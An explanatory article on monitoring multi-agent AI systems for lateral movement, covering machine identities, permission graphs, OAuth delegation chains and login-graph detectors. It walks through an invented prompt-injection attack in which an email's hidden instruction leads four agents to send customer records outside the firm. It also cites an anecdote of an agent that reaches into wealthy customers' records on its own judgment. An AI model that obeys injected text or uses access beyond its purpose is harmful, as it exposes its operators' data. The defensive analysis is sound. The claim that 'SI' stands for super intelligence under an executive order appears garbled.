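# Runtime monitoring of multi-agent AI systems: identity graphs, interaction graphs and the detection of lateral movement between agents

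## AI agents, their machine accounts, and what lateral movement means

Runtime monitoring of a multi-agent AI system means recording what AI agents do while they run and searching the record for signs of attack. Companies let agents read mail, query databases and change cloud infrastructure through accounts and keys issued to software. An attacker who gains control of one agent can try to reach everything that agent can reach, including other agents. Security teams call this lateral movement, a pattern they know from ordinary computer networks. Some tools look for it using graphs that map what each account may use, or what programs have sent to each other.

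### Agents and the links between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts on its environment, observes the outcome, and repeats. The software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input. They do not count a system without such a loop as an agent, however capable its model.

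A multi-agent system has at least two agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. They may communicate through structured calls between programs or messages in plain English. They can also influence each other without communicating directly, as when one agent writes a file to a shared folder and another reads it an hour later. Deliberately connected agents were still rare in mid-2026, according to the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted, except in coding tools where one agent starts several workers. Office assistants also interacted by accident through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, so their findings give only a rough impression of the market.

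Two open standards carry much of this traffic. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools and data. The agent's software runs a client for each server it uses, and the server exposes the tools. MCP's software development kits passed 400 million downloads a month in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions, so each request is now self-contained (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The request includes a client name, which the client supplies itself, and has the tool's name in a header that a proxy can read.

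Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. Each agent lists its abilities and its contact address in an "agent card", which other agents consult before they send it tasks. Version 1.0 of March 2026 added signed cards, which let an agent check cryptographically whose card it is reading, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

Sending a task in this way is delegation, in which one party lets another act on its behalf with some of its authority. A manager delegates to an agent when she connects it to her mailbox, and the agent delegates in turn when it assigns part of the work to another agent. Reid and colleagues hold that when one agent creates another, the new agent should generally receive a subset of its parent's permissions. That rule offers less protection when the agents already exist and each has its own account, because an agent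 with few permissions can pass a task to one with many and obtain results that its own account could not.

### Machine accounts

A non-human identity is an account or credential that software uses in place of a person. Common examples are:

- a service account, which belongs to a program in the way that an employee's account belongs to the employee;
- an API key, a secret string that a program sends with its requests to prove that it may make them;
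- an OAuth token, a pass that lets an application act on someone's account within set limits and without the password.

Identity teams disagree about whether an agent is one more item on this list. TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents* reports that "a slight majority" of 400 security leaders surveyed by the research firm Omdia regarded agents as a distinct category of identity, but it gives no percentage. An ebook by the same analyst, *AI Agents and Identity Security* (Thiemann, 2026), appears to cover the same survey, with the same sample size and the same average of 22 agent projects per organisation. It dates the fieldwork to 7–15 January 2026 and places the respondents in North America. BeyondTrust, which sells identity security software, commissioned the work.

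Respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) tended toward the opposite view. When asked what constitutes an AI identity, most chose service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots, and the Alliance concluded that organisations largely see AI identities as they see older non-human ones. This survey's sponsor was also a vendor, Oasis Security, which sells products for managing non-human identities. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the questions differed. A security manager can think of an agent as something new and still name its API key when asked for its identity.

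TechTarget argues that agents need a separate category because older non-human identities are mostly deterministic, while an agent may respond to the same input in several ways. This makes agents harder to monitor. The account of a nightly backup job makes much the same calls every night, so a departure stands out. An agent's calls vary with the day's work, so an unusual call is a weaker signal.

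Distinguishing an agent from its account is useful because an agent may hold several credentials or share one with other agents. If a log records only the account name, the investigator has to work out which agent acted.

In Thiemann's survey, 51% of organisations claimed complete visibility of how their agents connect to other agents and to MCP servers, and another 44% claimed it for some of their agents. Thiemann expects these beliefs to change as companies learn more about the agents that staff run without approval. The Cloud Security Alliance's figures give his view some support. More than 16% of organisations did not track the creation of new AI-related identities at all, and fewer than a quarter had formally adopted policies for creating or removing them.

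### Lateral movement

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods by the aim they serve. Its entry TA0008, Lateral Movement, covers the "techniques that adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network". Intruders seldom start on the machine they want, so they explore the network to find it and pass through several systems and accounts on the way. MITRE notes that they may install their own remote-access tools or use legitimate credentials with the tools already in place, and that the second approach may be stealthier.

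Several of MITRE's lateral movement techniques have close counterparts among agents. An attacker may steal an application access token and use it in place of a login (T1550.001). They may use a compromised account to write to colleagues who trust its owner (T1534, internal spearphishing). Or they may add malicious code to a file on a shared drive and wait for someone to open it (T1080, tainted shared content).

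MITRE also keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, *ATLAS* (2026), which has its own entry for lateral movement, created in October 2025. Most of the targets named in the entry are infrastructure, such as model registries, vector databases and training pipelines. According to the entry, agents may also be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

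The phrase "enter and control" does not fully fit agents. Someone who gets an agent to run one database query obtains the records without entering anything, and controls the agent only while the query runs. The definition of lateral movement therefore has to include use as well as control. Lateral movement is using one compromised machine, account or agent to gain control or use of another in the same environment. A compromised agent is any agent that serves an attacker, whether or not the attacker ever held its password.

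### Stolen credentials and redirected agents

An attacker can take over an agent's account by stealing its credential, such as an API key left in a configuration file, in a log or on a developer's laptop. The attacker can then make requests from their own machine, even when the agent is not running. These requests tend to leave signs that security teams have long looked for: connections from an unfamiliar address, at an odd hour, or with software the agent does not use. A careful attacker can suppress some of these signs, but is still operating from outside the agent, so any request could reveal the theft.

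An attacker can also use prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow instructions its operator did not give. The text may be in an email, a web page, a document or a tool's output. Prompt injection works because the model receives the operator's instructions and the material to be processed as text through the same channel, with no reliable boundary between them. The attacker never handles the agent's credential. The agent acts under its own account, from its usual machine and with its usual tools, so the redirection may produce no new login, exploit or account. Schneider (2026), in *AI agents as attack pivots*, calls this a new form of lateral movement because the agent uses authority already delegated to it to connect systems that were otherwise isolated.

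A redirected agent sometimes does something it has never done before, such as contacting an unknown server, and an ordinary alarm can catch that. An attacker can also combine redirection with credential theft. If the agent can read secrets, the attacker can inject text instructing it to send out a key, then use that key to log in from elsewhere.

Injected text can keep affecting an agent after the agent has read it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how hostile input alters the model's reasoning, which leads the agent to change its memory or call a tool. The tool changes something outside the agent, and the agent later observes that change and acts on it. Other agents may observe it too, but it is less certain how readily the process happens between agents than within one. Baek and colleagues examined 22 attack studies with public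 code or data and found that most of the evidence came from single-agent settings, though they caution that this describes their selection and not the whole field.

### An example with four agents

The following firm is invented. It runs four agents:

| Agent | Ordinary work | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Reads incoming mail | In one process with Planner |
| Planner | Assigns work, to Data only | In one process with Inbox |
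| Data | Queries the customer database | In its own container, on a service account it shares with Deploy |
| Deploy | Changes the firm's cloud account every hour, on a schedule | In its own container, on a service account it shares with Data |

A process is a running program with its own memory, and a container is a package that keeps a program apart from others on the same machine. One morning the following happens:

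1. Inbox reads an email from outside the firm, which contains a hidden instruction.
2. Inbox gives Planner a task that follows from the instruction.
3. Planner asks Data for customer records.
4. Data writes the records to a shared folder, together with the part of the instruction meant for Deploy.
5. An hour later Deploy reads the folder on its scheduled run and sends the file to an address outside the firm.

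Inbox has no access to the customer database, but it obtained the records through Planner and Data, without a stolen password or a software flaw in the usual sense. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a party with more privileges acts on behalf of one with fewer. In Thiemann's survey, 17% of respondents counted it among the identity risks that most concerned them, and the same share named delegation between agents.

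The task that Inbox passes to Planner resembles internal spearphishing, since it comes from a trusted internal sender. The file in the folder resembles tainted shared content. The file also gets around the firm's rule that Planner may assign work only to Data, because no agent sends Deploy a message.

Most of these events would look ordinary in a log. Inbox reads mail all day, Planner often gives Data work, and Data exists to run queries. Only the final transfer is clearly outside an agent's job, and a monitor that reacts after it is complete is too late. To connect the transfer with the email, the monitor has to link events an hour apart and follow a handover through a file. The task in step 2 crosses no network because it stays inside the process that Inbox and Planner share. Data and Deploy also share a service account, so a record that names only the account doesn't show which of them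 acted.

An attacker who had stolen the key to that service account would not have needed the email, Inbox or Planner. The attacker could have used the key to query the database directly and to change the firm's cloud account. The database log would then show the usual account connecting from an unusual place, which is much easier to look for.

The example is somewhat ahead of common practice, since Reid and colleagues found few firms that connect agents on purpose. The shared folder is the more typical part, because agents that nobody meant to connect can interact through it.

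### Measuring a detector

Suppose one day's log at this firm contains 10,000 harmless events and 10 malicious ones. A detector gives each event a suspicion score and flags everything above a cut-off the firm has chosen. It flags 8 of the malicious events and 100 of the harmless ones.

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of malicious events that the detector flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged events that are malicious, here 8 of 108, or 7.4%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.14. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, the firm's analyst would open twelve or thirteen false alarms for each malicious event flagged.

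All four figures depend on the cut-off. AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, covers every possible cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Average precision also covers the whole ranking. It is the mean of the precision values calculated at each malicious event, going down the list from the most suspicious event.

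AUC and average precision can differ widely. If a detector ranks 100 of the 10,000 harmless events first and the 10 malicious events immediately after them, its AUC is 0.99, because each malicious event outranks 9,900 of the harmless ones. Precision rises from 1/101 at the first malicious event to 10/110 at the last, for an average of 0.05. This is far better than the roughly 0.001 expected from a random ranking when malicious events are so rare, but an analyst still has to read 100 false alarms before reaching the first malicious event. A security team cannot judge from a published AUC near 1 whether the detector would be usable unless it also knows the precision or the share of malicious events in the data.

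## Mapping identities and permissions into a graph

An identity graph shows how far an attacker could get from a given agent using existing permissions. Its nodes are agents, accounts and resources, and its edges record which nodes may act as, call, read or write to which others. A security team builds the graph from configuration rather than from events, so in the four-agent firm it can show a route from Inbox to the customer database, but not whether anyone has used it.

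### Building the graph

No single system holds all the edges, so the team collects them from several:

- Access policies are the rules by which a database, file server or cloud service decides which account may do what. They supply the edges from accounts to resources.
- OAuth grants supply edges from agents to people's accounts, with limits such as "mail only".
- Agent registries list a firm's agents, their owners and the accounts they run on.
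- Tool configurations list the tools, MCP servers and other agents that an agent may call.
- Cloud audit logs record which account did what. They show when someone last used a permission, and they sometimes expose accounts missing from the registry.

These sources give the edges below for the example firm. The cloud account counts as a resource here because it represents the firm's rented servers and their settings.

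| From | Edge | To | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | may act as (mail only) | Office manager's account | OAuth grant |
| Office manager's account | may read | Mailbox | Access policy |
| Inbox | may call | Planner | Tool configuration |
| Planner | may call | Data | Tool configuration |
| Data and Deploy | may act as | Shared service account | Agent registry |
| Shared service account | may read | Database | Access policy |
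| Shared service account | may read, may write | Shared folder | Access policy |
| Shared service account | may write | Cloud account | Access policy |

The "mail only" limit has to stay attached to its edge. The office manager can presumably open her calendar and contacts too, and without the limit the graph would wrongly show that Inbox can also open them.

A registry contains only the agents that someone registered. Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of organisations had unknown agents running, although 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. Token Security, which sells identity products for agents, commissioned the survey and benefits from alarming results. The survey also found that many agents remain in place, with their credentials, after their work has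 ended. Audit logs help with both problems because they can reveal active accounts with no registry entry and registered agents that have done nothing for months, both of which are worth investigating. They help less when an employee runs an agent under her own login, since the log then shows only the employee.

The same agent also tends to appear under several names. Data, for example, might be a container in one system, a client ID in another and a service account in a third. In *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance*, Apostolu describes accounts scattered over directories, cloud platforms and individual applications, so that investigators must compare several logs to tell whether an attacker has taken over an account. Apostolu works in product marketing at Okta, an identity vendor, but the problem is familiar well beyond Okta's customers.

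To merge duplicates, the team looks for an identifier that is hard to fake, such as a key's fingerprint or a client ID issued by the firm's own login server. Names are poor evidence; in an MCP request, for example, the client supplies its own name. If the team misses a match, a route breaks and the graph understates what an attacker can reach, while a false match adds routes that do not exist. Shared accounts make false matches likely, because a tool that treats each account as one actor will merge Data and Deploy into one node. Giving agents and accounts separate nodes prevents this.

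### What Inbox can reach

The basic query finds everything reachable from one node. The program puts Inbox on a list, follows every edge that leaves it, and adds the nodes at the other ends. It repeats this for each new node until there are no new nodes to add. The resources on the final list are Inbox's reach.

Suppose first that the firm had given Data and Deploy separate accounts. Data's account can open the database and the shared folder, and Deploy's can open the shared folder and the cloud account. Inbox can reach only the mailbox with its own permissions. If the query also follows calls between agents, it goes from Inbox to Planner to Data, and Inbox's reach grows to include the database and the shared folder. The query stops there because Planner may not call Deploy.

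The attack in the example still reached Deploy, through a file. The query misses this because Deploy's permission to read the folder is an edge from Deploy to the folder, while the attacker's text travels from the folder to Deploy. To catch it, the team adds a rule that draws an edge from any agent with write access to a resource to any other agent with read access to it. The folder then links Data to Deploy, and Inbox reaches all four resources.

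| Edges the query follows | Separate accounts | Shared account |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox's own permissions | 1 (mailbox) | 1 (mailbox) |
| Also calls between agents | 3 (mailbox, database, folder) | 4 |
| Also the folder as a channel | 4 | 4 |

With the shared service account that the firm actually uses, Inbox reaches all four through delegation alone. Data is allowed to act as an account that has permission to change the cloud account, so the route needs neither Deploy nor the folder. Whether an attacker could use this route depends on Data's tools. If Data has only a database query tool, it has the permission but can't use it, so the attacker would have to get Data to disclose the credential. If Data can run arbitrary commands, the attacker can use the route. Anyone building the graph should therefore check both the account's permissions and the agent's tools before counting a resource as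 reached.

The rule about writers and readers also explains how the attack began. Anyone who knows the firm's address can write to the mailbox, and Inbox reads it, so the graph should have an edge from the outside world to Inbox. However, if 50 agents can all read and write one shared drive, the rule adds 50 × 49 = 2,450 edges, and every agent can then reach whatever any of the others can reach. This may reflect the risk accurately, but it does not help a team decide what to fix first. The team can reduce the number of edges by keeping only those for files that an agent reads automatically, as Deploy does on its hourly run.

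Edges between agents are also less certain than edges to resources. A database either accepts an account or rejects it, but Planner is allowed to ask Data for anything, and Data's response depends on the model, its instructions and how the attacker worded the request. The query counts every such edge as passable, so the figure of four means only that no rule stops the attacker, and the attack might still fail.

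### Earlier models of enterprise access

Security researchers were computing reach in this way long before companies had agents. Chen, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement*, modelled a company as a graph of users, machines and applications. One half of the graph records which users can log in to which machines. Let A be a table with a row for each user and a column for each machine, containing 1 where the user has access and 0 elsewhere. The product B = AᵀA then counts, for every pair of machines, the users who can log in to both. The vector r has a 1 for each machine that the attacker already holds. The computation repeats

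r ← min(1, r + Br)

until r stops changing, and the share of machines with a 1 is the attacker's reachability.

The firm's four resources can stand in for machines in this calculation. With separate accounts, an attacker who starts at the database reaches the folder in the first round, because Data's account opens both, and the cloud account in the second, because Deploy's account opens both it and the folder. An attacker who starts at the mailbox reaches nothing else, since no account opens both the mailbox and another resource. The calculation cannot represent one agent asking another for help, so reachability from the mailbox stays at one in four even though the attack in the example began there.

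The other half of the model comes closer, recording which machines communicate through which applications and the probability that an attacker can compromise each machine through a given application. Each machine also has a hardening level between 0 and 1, and is compromised when the combined probability from its compromised neighbours, capped at 1, exceeds that level. An agent graph could use the same form, replacing the chance that an exploit works with the chance that Data obeys a malicious request.

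That chance is hard to estimate, because the attacker chooses the wording and can try again. If Data obeyed 5% of malicious requests and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 64%. Chen and colleagues also lacked measured probabilities for their machines. They made 10% of the entries non-zero and drew those at random between 0 and 1, so the simulations that use these values compare defences but do not estimate how likely an attack is.

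The defence most relevant to agents is segmentation, which moves some of an account's access to a new account. The firm would do this by splitting the service account that Data and Deploy share. Chen and colleagues tested segmentation on a graph from a large enterprise, with 5,863 users, 4,474 machines and 8,413 records of who could log in where. They started each simulated attack from five random machines and averaged the results of ten trials. Starting with the machines that the most users could enter, they moved 15% of the access records to new accounts, which cut reachability to nearly a third of its initial value.

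They also derived a more elaborate method, which removes the edges that contribute most to the largest eigenvalue of B, a measure of how quickly routes multiply through the graph. They proved that a simple greedy version achieves at least 63% of the best possible score. Simply starting with the best-connected machines reduced reachability more, but required more new accounts. In the example firm, splitting the account lowers Inbox's reach through delegation from four resources to three, but the folder still connects Data to Deploy, so the same attack would still work.

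A graph can also show what people did instead of what the rules allow. *D2M* (Freitas, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) drew an edge between two machines whenever one had logged in to the other, using three data sets from Microsoft and Los Alamos National Laboratory with up to 223,399 logins. Its simulated attacker steals the credentials stored on each machine, then tries a neighbouring machine with probability 0.85 or jumps to a random ordinary machine with probability 0.15. The attacker can enter machines up to one privilege level above the best credential collected so far, and wins by reaching the domain controller, the server that decides who may log in. The researchers did not know which credentials the real machines held, so they assigned them at random under strict, medium and loose policies.

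A login graph omits permissions that nobody has used, although an attacker may be the first to use one. A permission graph includes even the rights that an administrator granted and forgot, so it shows access that does not matter from day to day. Many teams combine the two graphs by marking each permission with the date of its last use and removing the stale ones.

A shared account undermines that clean-up. Data has never changed the firm's cloud account, but Deploy does so every hour under the same service account. The log therefore shows the permission in constant use, and the team leaves it in place for both agents. An agent may also start using an old permission without an attacker's help. Computer Weekly's *When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract*, an opinion piece, describes an agent that reconciles accounts, finds an error it cannot explain, and decides to compare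 it with the records of wealthy customers. Every request is valid because the permissions did not include the purpose of the access. The piece does not name the company, so the case is better read as an illustration than as an incident.

### Tying a running agent to its identity

An edge from Data to an account is useful at runtime only if the monitor can verify that a given program is Data. A stored password or key is weak proof, because anyone who copies it can claim the same identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives cryptographic identities to running programs, or workloads, and SPIRE is software that implements it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists SPIFFE and SPIRE together as one way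 to identify and authenticate agents.

With SPIRE, an administrator describes each workload, for example by its container image and the operating system account it runs under. When a workload requests an identity, a SPIRE component on the same machine obtains the workload's properties from the operating system and the container platform, and compares them with the description. This check is called attestation. If the properties match, the workload receives a short-lived certificate or token containing its name, which SPIRE renews. The workload doesn't need a stored secret to get its identity, so an attacker has less to steal. Network proxies can check the same certificates when two workloads connect.

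Data and Deploy run in separate containers, so SPIRE could give them different names even though they appear to the cloud service as a single account. The administrator would have to describe them by container, because both would match a description based on their service account. Attestation cannot distinguish agents that share a process, so Inbox and Planner would share one identity.

A graph that is rebuilt every night can miss agents that exist for only a few minutes. A coding assistant could start a worker at noon, give it a credential and shut it down by one o'clock, and the worker would never appear in the graph. One workable answer is to keep a permanent node for each type of agent and give each copy a new identity, which the logs then record. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived, unique identities of this kind. It proposes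 tying each one to verifiable facts, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, and checking those facts at every critical operation.

Such a check would catch an attacker who replaced the model or altered the code. It would not catch prompt injection, which changes neither.

### What a token records about delegation

When one agent works for another, the system that receives the final request may need to identify the party on whose behalf it was made. OAuth token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, can record this. A program sends a token server a subject token, which identifies the party whose authority is requested, and can add an actor token, which identifies the party that would use that authority. The server checks the tokens and issues a new one for the next system.

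Suppose Planner exchanges the office manager's token for one that it can present to Data, and Data exchanges that token for one that the database accepts. The last token could contain these claims:

```
{
  "sub": "office-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "data",
    "act": { "sub": "planner" }
  }
}
```

The outer "sub" is the subject, the person whose authority the agents use. The outermost "act" is the current actor, Data, and the one nested inside it is the previous actor, Planner. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the token names only the subject. The database would then receive a token that identifies the office manager but no agent.

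For access decisions, RFC 8693 requires the receiving system to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor; earlier actors are "informational only". A database that follows the standard therefore cannot refuse Data's request because an untrusted agent appears further down the chain. A monitor may read the nested names because it isn't making an access decision, but its designers have to decide how far to trust them.

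The token server usually signs the whole token, which prevents anyone from altering the chain afterwards, but the earlier agents sign nothing. McGuinness points out in *OAuth Actor Receipts* that anyone reading the chain therefore has to trust that the current issuer preserved it accurately. If a token has passed through servers at two companies, the second can drop or misstate what the first recorded. The standard also does not specify what should happen when the same agent exchanges a token twice. Implementers have found the same name nested repeatedly, so the length of a chain is not a reliable count of handovers.

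Several proposals would strengthen the record. McGuinness's draft adds independently signed evidence of earlier steps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain a token discloses and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. One of the declared profiles discloses only the current actor, which protects confidentiality but prevents a monitor from seeing earlier actors in the token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types, which existing specifications lack. All of these are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF and which expire unless renewed.

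For now, a monitor that trusts the token server can rely on the subject and current actor named in a token. It can treat the earlier actors as leads and confirm them in the server's log, if the server keeps one, since each exchange should have left an entry there.

In the example, even a perfect chain would leave out much of the attack. Inbox hands its task to Planner inside one process without a token exchange, so the chain begins with Planner. Deploy reads the folder on its own schedule with its own authority, and its token has no link to Data. The token's subject is also misleading, because it names the office manager although the request came from a stranger's email. A token records whose authority an agent used, and in a prompt injection attack that is seldom the person who made the request. Booth and colleagues list tracking the sources of prompts and input data as a separate area of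 work, alongside delegation and logging.

### Tools that draw identity graphs

BloodHound, an open-source tool from the security company SpecterOps, runs reachability queries on Microsoft's directory services, which hold a company's users, groups and computers. Testers and defenders use it to find routes from an ordinary account to an administrator's. Its edges point in the direction an attacker would move. For example, a computer has an edge to each user logged in to it, because whoever controls the computer can steal that user's credentials. In the folder example, the edge direction needs the same reversal.

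In 2025 SpecterOps added OpenGraph, a BloodHound feature that lets users define their own node and edge types. A team could use it to load agents, tools and delegation rules, but would still have to write the program that collects them. BloodHound would find the route through the folder only if the team supplied that edge.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities in the company directory, so administrators can assign permissions to an agent and tell its logins from an employee's. It covers agents that someone created or registered through the directory, but not an agent that a developer runs on a laptop with another company's API key.

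Vendors' claims about detection need more caution than descriptions of what their products store. Freitas and colleagues, some of whom worked at Microsoft, wrote that their research had changed how Microsoft Defender approaches lateral movement, but this doesn't show how many attacks Defender catches. Token Security's chief executive told Biometric Update that older controls "don't work" for agents, and that every agent needs continuous limits tied to its purpose. The Computer Weekly piece proposes something similar, called intent-bound authorisation, in which a system grants a request only if it fits a goal registered in advance. Someone or something must then judge whether a request fits, and the malicious request in the example fits the goals of both Planner and Data fairly well.

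Agent-BOM, a research tool described in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), goes further in joining permissions to behaviour. It is a graph with two layers. The lower layer lists models, prompts, tools, code and long-term memory. The upper layer records what happened in a run, including the agent's goals, decisions and actions, and edges between the layers show which tool or memory each action used. An investigator finds where suspicious material entered, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, then checks permissions and approvals along the path. The team built a plug-in for OpenClaw, an agent runtime, and reports that the plug-in reconstructed four staged attacks, including one that spread through several agents. These tests can show that the graph holds the necessary links, but a security team would also need to know how many harmless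 runs match the queries used to find the attacks.

All of these graphs are copies of permissions that other systems enforce, and the copies go out of date. Next Generation Access Control, one of the standards that Booth and colleagues are considering, avoids the need for a copy by storing the access policy as a graph of users, objects, attributes and policy classes. A monitor could query the same graph used to decide whether to grant a request. The monitor would still need other sources for agents that read each other's files.

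### NIST's work on agent identity in 2026

NIST's February 2026 concept paper consisted mostly of questions, including how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment, and how to handle authority that one party uses on behalf of another. The proposed project covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so it would not initially cover another company's agent that connects through A2A. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

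In August NIST began a series of posts on the subject with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), which argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, but these address stolen credentials more than redirected agents.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, gives the most specific guidance, in ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a log that it cannot alter. The service account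 that Data and Deploy share does not meet the requirement for distinct identities.

Under the principles, fixed rules outside the model should also decide what an agent may access, so that injected text cannot widen its permissions. This protects the firm if Data requests access it lacks, but less so if Data already has the access, as it does to the customer database. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy takes several of the principles together, including controlled delegation and minimal permissions, and acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet meet all ten.

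NIST plans to test the principles in laboratory demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with working examples. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, was still soliciting comments in mid-November 2026, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September.

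## Detecting lateral movement in login and access records

A permission graph shows which routes an attacker could take. Security teams search login records to find out whether someone is taking one. Most published measurements of lateral movement detection come from such records, collected on networks of employees, laptops and servers rather than networks of agents.

### From login records to a graph

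A login record usually contains the account, the source and destination machines, and the time. *Lateral Movement Detection via Time-aware Subgraph Classification on Authentication Logs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a record in which user U32 logs in from computer C815 to computer C625. A detector turns this record into an edge from C815 to C625, labelled with the account and the type of login.

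Detectors differ in how they handle time. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, distinguishes three kinds of graph. Suppose that Deploy, in the four-agent firm, logs in every hour to the server that holds the shared folder:

- A static graph combines all the logins in the record, so Deploy's logins become a single edge.
- A windowed graph is a series of graphs, one for each fixed period. With one-hour windows, Deploy adds one edge to each of 24 graphs a day.
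- A continuous-time graph keeps every login as a separate edge with its exact time.

If an attacker used Deploy's container to log in to the same server at 3.17 a.m., between two scheduled runs, the static graph would not change. The windowed graph already has an edge for that hour, so it would change only if it also counted logins. The continuous-time graph would show an extra login at an unusual time. It would also show every harmless irregularity, and Larroche notes that the extra detail takes more computing time and can produce more false alarms.

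### Scoring an edge

The simplest detector flags any edge that has not appeared recently. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) reports that this rule would have raised over 24,000 alerts in 15 months at Dropbox, the file storage company, or about 1,600 a month, even with most of the irrelevant logins removed. People log in to unfamiliar machines when they are on call, start a job or come back from a long holiday.

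Later detectors estimate how likely each login was, given everything before it. They borrow from link prediction, which shops use to guess what a customer will buy next. The model summarises each machine's past connections as a list of numbers, then uses two machines' lists to calculate the probability of an edge between them. Euler (King and Huang, 2023, *Euler*) and Argus (Xu, Shu and Li, 2024, *Understanding and Bridging the Gap Between Unsupervised Network Representation Learning and Security*) both work on windowed graphs. In each window, a graph neural network updates every machine's numbers from those of its neighbours, and a second network carries the result forward to the next window. Pikachu, a third much-cited detector, uses continuous time.

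Larroche (2025), in *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model*, gives an explicit scoring function. Let u be the source of a login, v its destination and r its type. A model that has the graph of past logins gives each possible edge a raw score g, which is higher for likelier edges. The program converts the raw scores into probabilities:

p(v | u, r) = exp(g(u, r, v)) / Σ exp(g(u, r, v′))

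where the sum runs over every possible destination v′. It calculates the probability of the source given the destination, p(u | v, r), in the same way. The anomaly score is then

s = −log( min{ p(v | u, r), p(u | v, r) } ).

Suppose Deploy's container logs in to the database server for the first time. The model's raw scores for Deploy's possible destinations are 0 for the database server, 4 for the file server and 5 for the cloud console. Their exponentials are 1, 54.6 and 148.4, so the probability of the database server is 1/204, or 0.0049. For the possible sources of a database login, the raw scores are 3 for Data's container and 0 for Deploy's, so Deploy's probability is 1/21.1, or 0.047. The smaller probability, 0.0049, gives an anomaly score of 5.3. A login with a probability of one half in both directions would score 0.7. Because the score uses the smaller probability, a login stands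 out if it is unusual for either machine.

An edge that already exists in the graph of past logins scores 0. To keep some sensitivity to timing, Larroche's detector scores each login against two graphs and averages the results. One graph covers all earlier windows, and the other only those most like the current window. If Deploy had last used the database server during a migration a year ago, the login might score 0 against the first graph and 5.3 against the second, for an average of about 2.7.

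This rule also adds an attacker's own logins to the record of past activity. In Larroche's tests, malicious edges generally scored high on their first appearance and lower when the attacker repeated them. He considers this acceptable because detecting each edge once is enough, but a team that misses an edge's first appearance is less likely to catch it when it is repeated.

### How Hopper joins logins into paths

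Ho and colleagues took a different approach with Hopper, a detector that assigns a cause to each login before evaluating it. They reasoned that an intruder moves through a network to reach something the first victim could not access. The intruder must therefore obtain someone else's credentials and use them on a machine that the first victim could not reach. Hopper tests for both a switch of credentials and access that the original user lacked.

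Login records do not identify the user whose account began a chain of logins. Suppose an attacker takes over Alice's laptop and logs in to server Y as Alice. The attacker then steals the credentials of Bob, an administrator, from Y and uses them to log in to server Z. The record of the second login contains Bob's name but not Alice's.

Hopper works backwards from each login to find its possible causes. An earlier login counts as a possible cause if it was to the machine the later one came from and happened no more than 24 hours before, which was the longest session Dropbox allowed. Hopper repeats the search for each cause it finds, building one or more paths. If a path starts at a laptop, Hopper treats the laptop's owner as the causal user, the person who started the path. If it starts at a server, the causal user is the account named in the first login.

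In the example, the login to Z has Alice's login to Y as a possible cause. What happens next depends on whether Bob also logged in to Y during the previous 24 hours:

- If he did not, someone on Y must have switched to his credentials. Hopper calls this a clear switch and raises an alert if the path includes any machine that Alice has not used in the past 30 days.
- If he did, he may have made the login to Z himself. Hopper calls the path unclear. It checks whether the path includes a machine new to Alice, and if so it calculates how unusual the path is.

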